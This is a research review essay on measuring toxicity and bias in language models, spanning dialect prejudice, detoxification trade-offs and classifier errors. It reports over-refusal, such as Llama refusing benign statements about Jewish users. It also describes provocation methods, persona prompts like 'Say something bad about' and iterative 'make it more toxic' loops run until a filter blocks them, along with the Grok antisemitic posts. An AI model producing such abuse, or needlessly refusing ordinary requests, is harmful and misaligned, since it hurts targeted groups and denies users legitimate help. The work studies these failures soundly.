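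These complaints support naming the harm and its target, because nobody can check whether a measure works without knowing what it is meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend that designers define the concept before building the test. The interviews also show drawbacks to this approach. Nine participants said that measuring representational harms takes more or different information than measuring harms such as privacy violations. Many had built their own tests from private data, and Harvey and colleagues note that the more closely a test fits one setting, the harder it is to reuse in another.

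The sample is small and probably skewed towards people who had problems. The researchers got one interview from 73 unsolicited emails, and they say the study can't show how common the problems are.

### Headings, teams and budgets

A practical objection to dropping the dispute over headings is that organisations use headings to divide up work. A developer may have one team for fairness and another for safety. If the fairness team checks only for stereotypes and the safety team reports only a total toxicity score, a pattern of slurs against Roma people may fall to neither team, even if it has been carefully described. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* does not list counting slurs among the usual tests for bias, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

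The interviews give this objection some indirect support. Time was short, and five participants said they put off measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* adds that some participants' colleagues thought openly demeaning text was not worth measuring because models with safety training were so unlikely to produce it. Nobody in either paper reports that a harm went unmeasured because it was under the wrong heading. The participants describe competition for attention, in which a narrowly described harm could be passed over because it looks rare, whereas "toxicity" already has a standard test.

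The objection is a good reason to keep broad headings for assigning work, but a harm can still fall under more than one heading. An evaluator can first record the type of harm and the target, as the FairPrism annotators did, and then count the same output in both a toxicity report and a bias report. One team still has to be responsible for fixing the problem, or each may leave it to the other. For slurs, that should probably be the team that already searches for rare but severe outputs, provided it reports results for each target group.

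## Does model toxicity fall more heavily on some groups?

Reporting toxicity separately for each target group can show whether a model produces more abuse about some groups than others. Researchers made such comparisons before ChatGPT, and most found differences. But the worst-affected groups varied between studies, and most of the abuse they scored came from models the researchers had deliberately provoked.

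### Sentence completion in early models

Some of the older tests use models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word rather than chat. Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, wrote templates such as "X is known for ___", replaced X with terms for LGBTQIA+ people, and collected the most probable completions from five of these models. They first counted a completion as harmful if it appeared in HurtLex, a list of hurtful words, and 7% of the top completions did. They also ran the whole sentences through Perspective and counted those with an "Identity attack" score above 0.5 as harmful. This share was 13%, partly because Perspective also picks up sentences with no hurtful word, such as "The demisexual was hired as a joke".

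The most alarming figure was for demisexual people, who feel sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond. Perspective flagged 87% of the sentences that one version of BERT completed about them. Nozza and colleagues read the 13 flagged sentences and found that four were positive or neutral. The percentage implies 15 sentences in total, so removing the four mistakes lowers the rate to 9 in 15, or 60%. That is still very high, but it is based on very few sentences.

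Nozza and colleagues argue that models should never produce harmful completions, or should at least produce them at the same rate regardless of gender or sexuality. Their evidence mostly concerns the first requirement. The 13% is an average over LGBTQIA+ terms, so it shows that attacks are common but not whether they are more common than attacks on straight people. The closest comparison is for BERTweet, a model trained on tweets. By the word-list measure, 11.4% of its top completions about LGBTQIA+ people were harmful, against 3.5% in an earlier test with sentences about men and women. With five completions per template, the gap narrowed to 8.9% against 6.7%. HurtLex also lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word, so some of the gap may come from completions that repeat the subject of the sentence.

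Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, compared marginalised groups with others directly. The test has 78 neutral words for groups, such as "Asian" and "Dutch", and 21 pairs of words, one profane and one nice. Combining them gives 1,638 pairs of sentences, which differ only in whether they read, say, "You are a dumb" or "You are a friendly" before the name of the group. For each pair, Elsafoury checked which word made the rest of the sentence more probable according to the model. The score is

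SOS = (pairs in which the profane version scores higher) / (all pairs)

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and anything higher means that the model associates the groups with profanity.

Three models gave mixed results, and none of the gaps between marginalised and other groups was statistically significant. For race, BERT scored 0.58 for marginalised groups and 0.50 for the others, while ALBERT scored 0.54 and 0.59. For religion, all three models associated profanity more with the non-marginalised groups. Elsafoury suggests that the models may connect profanity with any mention of religion or sexual orientation, as if the subjects themselves were taboo. Disability scored between 0.54 and 0.68, but the list had no words for people without disabilities to compare it with.

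Elsafoury also found that the scores for marginalised groups correlated strongly with surveys of how many women, LGBTQ people and members of ethnic minorities had experienced hate online. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation has only three data points, one for each group, and three points often fall close to a line by chance.

### ChatGPT with a persona

In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using. They gave it 90 personas, including Muhammad Ali, Richard Nixon and "a bad person", and asked it about more than 100 subjects, including races, genders, religions, countries and professions. The prompt was usually "Say something bad about" the subject. They collected five answers for each persona and subject and kept the highest Perspective score.

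ChatGPT's toxicity score averaged 0.11 without a persona, and it usually refused to answer. When told to speak as "a bad person", it averaged 0.62 and answered 96% of the time. Averaged over personas, toxicity toward different races varied about threefold, which Deshpande and colleagues attribute to "inherent discriminatory biases" in the model.

Surprisingly, answers about Northern Europeans scored highest for toxicity, at 0.29, and answers about Africans scored lowest, at 0.10. Answers about men and non-binary people were also more toxic than answers about women. Answers about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than answers about heterosexual people, which is a more familiar pattern. When ChatGPT played dictators, its answers about countries with a colonial past were more toxic than its answers about other countries, although the prompts did not mention politics.

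Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the cause is the human feedback used to train ChatGPT not to be abusive. If the people giving feedback were stricter about insults to Africans or women than about insults to Northern Europeans or men, training would have suppressed the first kind more. They did not test this, but it would explain why the gap is the reverse of the usual pattern of online abuse.

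The gap is clearly bias in the sense of unequal treatment. Someone more concerned with racial hierarchy would care more that ChatGPT could be made to abuse Africans at all.

### Which groups a model attacks unprompted

In these tests the researcher names the target, but Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024), in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, also let the model add its own. They started with a sentence saying that a group "are nice people" or "are not nice people", then told the model to make the sentence more toxic and said it "may add different target groups". They repeated the instruction with each new answer until a safety filter blocked the exchange or the model began to repeat itself.

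The study mainly tested Google's PaLM 2 with its filter at the weakest setting, which was supposed to block only content with a high probability of harm. The starting sentences covered 1,266 groups: 50 religions, 193 nationalities and 1,023 ethnic groups. Two sentences for each group and 30 combinations of settings made 75,960 runs, and 93% of them produced at least one version that was more toxic.

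The filter protected some groups better than others. It blocked the first request in 24% of runs about religions, 11% of those about nationalities and only 5% of those about ethnic groups. Runs about religions lasted 3.5 steps on average, compared with 5.2 for ethnic groups. Many of the ethnic groups are minorities that few people outside their region have heard of, and the filter's designers may never have considered them.

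PaLM 2 often targeted women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people, even though they were not among the 1,266 starting groups. Dutta and colleagues found calls to kill or deport people and to take away women's right to vote. Text about Jews used words also found in Nazi propaganda, such as "vermin". Several smaller models, including Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, produced comparable abuse, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same test. Google strengthened PaLM 2's protections after the researchers reported the problem.

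In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) searched this project's Mistral 7B output for attacks on people with mental illnesses, who were also absent from the starting sentences. They built a network from 190,599 texts. Each point is a group that the model attacked, and a link joins two groups when the model attacked one and then the other in the next step. Mental-health groups made up 0.8% of the points but had 2% of the total weight of the links. On average, a run could also reach them from other targets in fewer steps.

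This shows that Mistral's output attacked people with mental illnesses more than it attacked its average target, but not that they fared worse than women or Muslims. The network has more than 24,000 points, and the 2,500 most frequent names account for 92% of all mentions, so the average target is a group that the output hardly ever mentioned. Magu and colleagues also studied only one model, which is now old.

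### Newer models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give the broadest recent comparison. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on roughly 250,000 ToxiGen statements about 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic and half are benign. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one, such as agreement with a hateful statement.

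The table gives the percentage of toxic statements that led to an unsafe answer, for five of the models and five of the groups.

| Model | Women | Jewish people | Muslims | LGBTQ people | People with mental disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 4.58 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 8.99 |
| Jais-7B | 3.80 | 2.54 | 1.37 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
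| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures don't support their conclusion that models protect racial and religious groups well and disabled people poorly. People with mental disabilities had clearly the worst rate in only one model, Airavata, which was developed for India. In DeepSeek-R1-7B they had the best rate of all 13 groups. In other models, the group with the worst rate was women, Latinos, Asians or Jewish people.

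Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. ToxiGen has roughly 9,500 toxic statements about women and 9,900 about Muslims, so Llama-3.1-8B's rates of 0.20% and 0.04% correspond to about 19 and 4 unsafe answers. When Al Hasan and Biswas used a different model as judge, Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate rose tenfold, from 0.11% to 1.12%, which is a bigger difference than the fivefold gap between women and Muslims. Airavata's gap is much better supported, because its 9% rate for mental disability amounts to more than 800 unsafe answers.

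The same models also refused harmless requests unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the benign statements about Jewish people, the highest rate for any group and about twice its overall rate. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The extra refusals did not obviously protect anyone, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers about Jewish people was also its second highest among the groups.

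Al Hasan and Biswas tested only in English, and they tested none of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has compared commercial chatbots in English and Persian. According to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*, it found in 2026 that the most widely used chatbots all identified and rejected antisemitism less well in Persian. This is an inequality between languages rather than between groups, since other groups may also be less protected in Persian. The research also concerns how chatbots respond to antisemitism, not how often they produce it.

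### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked about someone who appeared to be celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. Grok pointed to that person's Jewish surname and wrote that Hitler "would have called it out and crushed it". It also called a Polish leader a "traitor" and wrote a poem in Turkish threatening President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

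X removed posts the same day, after complaints from users and the ADL. According to KSL's *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints*, Grok's account described the episode as a "slip-up" caused by engaging with a fake account.

xAI's fuller explanation came a few days later. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, the company traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back some old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. One of them made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Another instruction was deliberate. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the previous weekend xAI had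 told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

xAI and its owner did not quite agree about the cause. The company's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model". On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The post appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

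The two accounts are compatible if the instructions brought out something the model had already learned. The instruction about political incorrectness, as quoted, names no group, so Grok's attention to a Jewish surname must have come from the model's training or the posts it was answering. Grok had also failed in a similar way before. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators asked the company about a May 2025 update, after which Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI had blamed that on an "unauthorized modification".

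The incident shows that a deployed chatbot can produce hate speech on a large scale without a researcher asking for it. It also fits Jeremy Waldron's account of hate speech better than a private chat does, because anyone on X could see the posts. But it doesn't show how unequally Grok's abuse fell on different groups, since the news reports describe the worst posts and nobody published a count by group. The attacks on politicians were closer to Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy than to a slur.

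### Why groups are hard to compare

The scores come from classifiers or judges, which can make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose a model abuses groups A and B equally, in 5% of its texts about each. A classifier catches 90% of this abuse, but it also flags 10% of the harmless texts about group A and 2% of those about group B. The flagged shares are then

- group A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%
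- group B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

The model looks more than twice as toxic about group A, although it treats both groups the same. Such mistakes are realistic. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, point out that merely mentioning a word such as "gay" can raise a toxicity score. The four harmless sentences about demisexual people may be examples of this. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), the accuracy of toxicity detection ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the target group.

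This problem could account for part of the high rates that Nozza and colleagues found. It is a less likely explanation of the ChatGPT result, because classifiers mostly err by overrating the toxicity of text about marginalised groups, and Northern Europeans got the highest scores in that study. Dutta and colleagues' evidence about added targets hardly depends on classifiers, since readers can see for themselves which groups the model attacked.

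A second difficulty is that provoked output differs from what a model produces in ordinary use. Few people ask a chatbot to make a sentence about Nigerians more toxic, then repeat the request five times. The wording of the request also affects toxicity. Deshpande and colleagues found an average toxicity of 0.28 for "Say something bad about" a subject and 0.17 for "Say something about" it. More than 8% of answers to the plain version still scored above 0.5, though these answers came from ChatGPT with a persona.

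Provoking a model is still a reasonable way to test it. The HELM tests found that abuse is very rare on ordinary tasks, which makes groups hard to compare, and a determined user can provoke a model as easily as a researcher can. But the results describe what the model would do for that user, and the groups may rank differently for everyone else.

People also write about different groups in different contexts. BOLD, a widely used set of prompts, uses the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences to try to avoid artificial requests. A model completes them, and the evaluator compares the toxicity and tone of the completions between groups. But Wikipedia's sentences about one religion may describe wars, while those about another describe meditation, and a model that continues them faithfully will stay on the subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*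 that when prompts come from natural text, it is hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the prompts.

BOLD also has the opposite weakness, because its prompts are so mild. Al Hasan and Biswas report that every model had a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% on BOLD. That figure is uninformative because they define the rate as the share of toxic prompts that lead to unsafe answers, and BOLD contains no toxic prompts.

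Al Hasan and Biswas partly correct for unequal prompts when they compare refusal rates, adjusting for the share of prompts that are toxic but not for differences in subject matter. Suppose a model refuses 20% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whatever the group. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another, the overall refusal rates will be 18% and 12%, and the model will seem to treat the groups differently. To avoid this, they calculate the rates for toxic and benign prompts separately, then combine them in the same proportions for every group. In Llama-3-8B, this changed no group's refusal rate by more than 1.2 percentage points.

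A group's fame also complicates the comparison when the model picks the targets. PaLM 2 may have added women and Jews more often than, say, the Sámi of northern Scandinavia because it was more hostile to them, or because its training data mentioned them far more often. Either way, women and Jews received more abuse. But a small group that a model rarely mentions could be attacked in a larger share of those mentions. To find out, a researcher would have to divide the number of attacks on each group by the number of times the model mentions it.

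### What follows for the dispute about bias

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that models can produce more abuse about some groups than others. The threefold gap in ChatGPT's scores, Airavata's answers about mental disability and the new targets in PaLM 2's output come from different methods, and no single flaw explains all three. It is much less clear which groups fare worst, because the order changes from model to model and dominant groups sometimes receive the most abuse. There is also no good evidence about whether today's leading chatbots abuse some groups more than others in ordinary use.

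The order probably varies because models differ in their training data and in how developers train them. Wald and Pfahler tested the effect of training data by further training six copies of one small model, GPT-Neo, each on posts from a different online community. The communities included stock traders, opponents of COVID-19 restrictions, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. When given the same prompts about different groups, the six copies showed biases that differed in kind and strength.

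These findings support the claim that toxicity can be biased, but they don't show that toxicity and bias are the same thing. If they were, researchers wouldn't need to test whether a model's toxicity fell unequally on different groups, and the answer wouldn't vary between models.

People who regard slurs as bias can fairly reply that the most relevant evidence is what the models wrote, and that their view never depended on unequal rates. PaLM 2 produced text that compared Jews to vermin and text that argued women should not vote. Such text presents those groups as inferior, regardless of what the model wrote about anyone else.

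An overall toxicity score is a poor guide to whether a model is biased. Evaluators might reasonably treat any toxicity as a sign of bias if it nearly always fell on subordinate groups, but the evidence is too mixed for that. ChatGPT's most toxic answers about race concerned Northern Europeans, and Dutta and colleagues obtained abuse of both Democrats and Republicans.

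## Does reducing toxicity also reduce bias?

Efforts to make language models less toxic have usually reduced toxicity or open prejudice a great deal, but have often left other biases unchanged. Several research teams have tested versions of the idea that a model becomes less biased as it becomes less toxic, as one might expect if toxicity were simply a kind of bias. Some detoxified older models and measured bias before and after. Others looked for bias in newer models that developers had already trained to be polite.

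### Detoxifying GPT-2

Yang and colleagues, who also proposed the separate definitions of toxicity and bias, ran the most direct test. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that was not trained to be polite, and 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a gendered word. They paired each prompt with a gender-swapped copy, then compared what the model wrote about men and women.

One of their measures of bias was the gap in regard. Regard, which Emily Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a classifier's estimate of how favourably a text presents the person or group it describes. It differs from sentiment, which is emotional tone. "She was thrilled with her career as a pickpocket" has a cheerful tone but presents the woman unfavourably. The sentence also isn't toxic, since it contains nothing rude or threatening.

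DExperts removed toxicity more effectively than the other existing methods. It runs two helper models alongside GPT-2, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text. It makes a word more probable if the non-toxic helper gives it a higher probability than the toxic one does. The table compares DExperts with four other methods. The gaps are differences between texts about men and texts about women, so lower figures are better.

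| Method | Aim | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Regard gap (%) | Toxicity gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unaltered | None | 71.4% | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| DExperts | Less toxicity | 19.7% | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) | Less toxicity | 52.6% | 0.77 | 25.1 |
| UDDIA-t (Yang and colleagues' own detoxification) | Less toxicity | 28.3% | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| Trigger (a string of words added before the prompt) | Less bias | 40.9% | 0.25 | 24.6 |
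| A-INLP (removal of gender information from word predictions) | Less bias | 36.0% | 0.40 | 35.4 |

With DExperts, the regard gap rose from 0.81 to 0.87, measured over 175 pairs of prompts with no margin of error. Yang and colleagues conclude that DExperts amplified social bias, but the rise is too small to show that, and it is safer to say only that the gap did not fall. Their own method, UDDIA-t, is a better example of amplification, because its regard gap was about 40% larger than GPT-2's.

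The toxicity gap is stronger evidence. DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by nearly three quarters, but the difference between the genders hardly changed. If the method had worked equally well on texts about men and women, the gap should have shrunk roughly in line with toxicity. Altogether, the team tested eight methods that each targeted only one of the two problems, toxicity or bias. All eight lowered toxicity, one of them barely, and seven widened the toxicity gap.

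The debiasing methods reduced toxicity more than the detoxification methods reduced bias, though A-INLP also made GPT-2's text much less fluent. Less biased text can still be offensive. In one demonstration, the debiasing half of UDDIA reversed the usual racial roles in sentences about a slave and a plantation manager, but Yang and colleagues note that the results were still offensive to both people.

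### How bias can rise while average toxicity falls

The deviation measure that Dasu and colleagues use for bias shows how this can happen. It comes with HolisticBias, a set of 566,000 prompts about social groups, sorted into 13 categories such as gender, nationality and age. For each subgroup *g* in a category, *T*(*g*) is the average toxicity of the texts about it, and *T̄* is the average of all the subgroups' averages. The bias score is

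*B* = Σ |*T*(*g*) − *T̄*|

Suppose a model scores 0.20 for each of four subgroups, so that *T̄* is 0.20 and *B* is 0. Detoxification lowers three of the scores to 0.02, but the fourth only to 0.14. The average drops to 0.05, while *B* rises to 3 × 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.18. The model is now less toxic towards every subgroup but more biased. Deshpande and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened to ChatGPT.

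A low average toxicity, *T̄*, limits the bias score, *B*. Toxicity scores cannot be negative, so with *n* subgroups *B* cannot exceed 2(*n* − 1) × *T̄*. For four subgroups with an average of 0.05, the maximum is 0.30, which the model would reach if all its toxicity fell on one subgroup. A model with no toxicity would have no bias by this measure, so testing for stereotypes expressed politely requires a different measure.

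### Sexist sentences that are not toxic

Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, built such a measure. Annotators read 8,799 sets of four sentences and picked the most and the least stereotypical in each. Liu converted their choices into scores from −1 to 1 for 2,976 sentences, then trained three small language models to predict the scores of new sentences. The predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.79 to 0.81.

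Liu then applied these models to 13,631 statements, 1,809 of which earlier researchers had labelled sexist, and compared the results with Perspective's toxicity scores. The sexist statements generally had higher stereotype scores than the others, but the toxicity scores did not separate the two groups. Liu presents only scatter plots of 400 sexist and 400 other statements and gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much better the stereotype scores were at separating them.

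Toxicity and stereotyping still overlapped. In a set of 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit, hate speech had higher stereotype scores than the other comments. Adding the stereotype score to hate speech classifiers also improved their results in nine of ten comparisons, which suggests that the score contains information relevant to hate speech that the classifiers lacked.

These statements came from people, so Liu's results show what a toxicity score can detect, not how detoxification changes a model. But a developer who used only toxicity scores to choose training text or check a model's output would probably miss much of the polite sexism.

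### Polite models and African-American English

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to be polite also removes prejudice that it never states. They adapted a linguistics method in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

The team took 2,019 tweets in African-American English and translated them into standard American English. For example, one tweet ends "they be feelin too real", and its translation ends "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated the test with tweets in the two dialects that differed in meaning. The prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers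 also asked the models about African Americans openly.

They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. Yet most of the models openly described African Americans with adjectives more positive than any in those surveys. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives for African Americans were all favourable, including "brilliant", but the top adjectives for the dialect were all unfavourable.

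Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 comes closest to a before-and-after test, because only GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the open stereotypes improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The dialect stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The two models also differed in other ways, so human feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

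Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match speakers with jobs, and the models assigned less prestigious ones to speakers of African-American English. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the dialect's speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the dialect's speakers and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. The hiring test is more realistic than the trial, because a recruiter might plausibly feed applicants' posts into a language model, while no court would try anyone on the basis of a tweet.

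The experiment shows that training can remove open contempt for a group without changing how a model judges people who sound like members of that group. It did not use toxicity scores, though a toxicity classifier might catch the open contempt. The researchers suggest that developers removed open racism because they knew to look for it. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

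Newer models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three generally favoured standard English when they rated the tweets separately, though many of the differences were small. The gap usually grew when they rated both versions of a tweet together, as a model ranking job applicants would. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average.

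In this side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that open prejudice had faded. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect, while the prompts in the earlier test were about African Americans. A model could have learned to describe Black people favorably and still treat their dialect as bad English.

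In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B prompts from BOLD, either with a statement of the user's race or with the instruction in dialect. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in African-American English, they almost never refused, but their answers contained more negative content, particularly about politics and religion. The dialect condition used a single instruction that began with "Yo", while the standard version was formal, so informality may explain some of the difference.

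There is also evidence that politeness training reduces some biases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are ...". Nearly all the models without such training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the trained ones did. Hostility to outsiders is often openly rude, which may be why training reduces it more than it reduces prejudice about dialect.

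### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on three standard bias tests. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype.

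The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test, based on one that psychologists use with people. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group labels after each. In one test the labels were "boy" and "girl", and the words were seven sciences and seven arts subjects. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper (2024), gives the scoring formula. It adds the share of "girl" labels that went to arts subjects to the share of "boy" labels that went to sciences, then subtracts 1. In GPT-4's sample answer, five of the seven "girl" labels went to arts subjects and five of the seven "boy" labels to sciences:

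5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. When asked to label eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words "white" or "black", GPT-4 labeled every pleasant word "white" and every unpleasant word "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The test forces a choice, so it may make a weak association look strong. The researchers therefore also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, but when asked to assign two workshops to a married couple, it tended to give the management workshop to Ben and the wedding workshop to Julia. This resembles the courteous advice to put women on the reception desk. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations, but they also appeared for 19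 of the 21 stereotypes.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had given the most consistent results. They ran it with and without "reasoning", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
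|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models all showed substantial bias. Reasoning greatly reduced it in Claude and apparently in OpenAI's models, although the OpenAI figures compare two different models. It made almost no difference in Gemini or Llama. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it does not weaken every learned association. Perhaps it lets some models identify a stereotype and apply their safety training.

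*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports similar results for medical topics. The average score over 12,000 runs was 0.38, and the larger models did worse, with ChatGPT-4o scoring 0.45 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scoring 0.22. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores may not describe current chatbots.

The tests that GPT-4 passed measured bias, not toxicity. Bai and colleagues found that two ways of measuring bias gave different results, which supports the people who count slurs as bias as much as it supports their opponents.

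### Can toxicity still be a kind of bias?

People can count hate speech as bias without claiming that all kinds of bias rise and fall together. Stereotyping and erasure are both representational harms, but a developer could reduce one by increasing the other. A model that stopped mentioning bisexual people altogether would produce no stereotypes about them, but it would erase them, which is still a representational harm.

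Undisputed measures of bias also don't always change together in these experiments. In a separate gender test by Yang and colleagues, the Trigger method narrowed the regard gap from 3.74 to 3.01 but increased the distance between the word probabilities for men and women from 15.2 to 21.0. Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models, while bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. When Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both dialects the same ratings, the side-by-side gap narrowed for four traits, including rudeness, and widened for the other eight, including intelligence.

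Reducing one bias can also reduce others. In several models, Dasu and colleagues switched off parts that contributed to unequal toxicity between genders, and found that unequal toxicity by race, nationality, age and sexual orientation also fell, by up to 65%. Whether one fix reduces two problems depends largely on how the model learned them and what the fix changes.

This reply is convincing, but someone who makes it cannot then cite a case in which toxicity and stereotyping both fell as proof that toxicity is bias. Classifying toxicity as bias has to rest on the argument that slurs rank groups, which none of these experiments tested.

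The experiments are also a poor test of that view because the view concerns only toxicity aimed at groups, and a method could lower Perspective's general score considerably just by removing profanity. None of these teams ran a fairer test, which would count slurs and other hate speech separately before and after detoxification and compare the change with the change in stereotypes.

The results show that toxicity scores and bias scores cannot substitute for each other. A developer who tracked only toxicity would have considered DExperts a great success and missed the gap between men and women. Trigger had a very small regard gap but still produced toxic text for 41% of prompts. Developers therefore have to measure both, and it helps to try to reduce both. The full version of UDDIA, which Yang and colleagues designed to reduce toxicity and bias together, cut the share of prompts with a toxic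 continuation to 10.0% and the regard gap to 0.24, the lowest figures of any method they tested. Even then, the toxicity gap between the genders was 15.4, about three quarters of what it had been in the original GPT-2.

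## Who bears the errors of toxicity filters

Developers use toxicity classifiers to filter training text and chatbots' answers. These classifiers sometimes flag harmless text (a false positive), which mainly harms the person who wrote it, and sometimes pass abusive text (a false negative), which mainly harms the people it attacks. Both mistakes can do the most harm to the groups that developers want to protect.

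### How identity words become signs of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw explained how this happens. They had trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The cause was in the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same proportion, then the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

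0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation for "white" gives about 12%. On this data, a classifier that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right about those comments more than half the time. The data had too few harmless comments about gay people for the classifier to learn to use the rest of the sentence instead.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. To measure the effect, they took about 50 identity words, calculated how far the false positive rate for each was from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, while general accuracy hardly changed. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text did not help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later Jigsaw model built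 with this method also had less bias against such words, though some remained.

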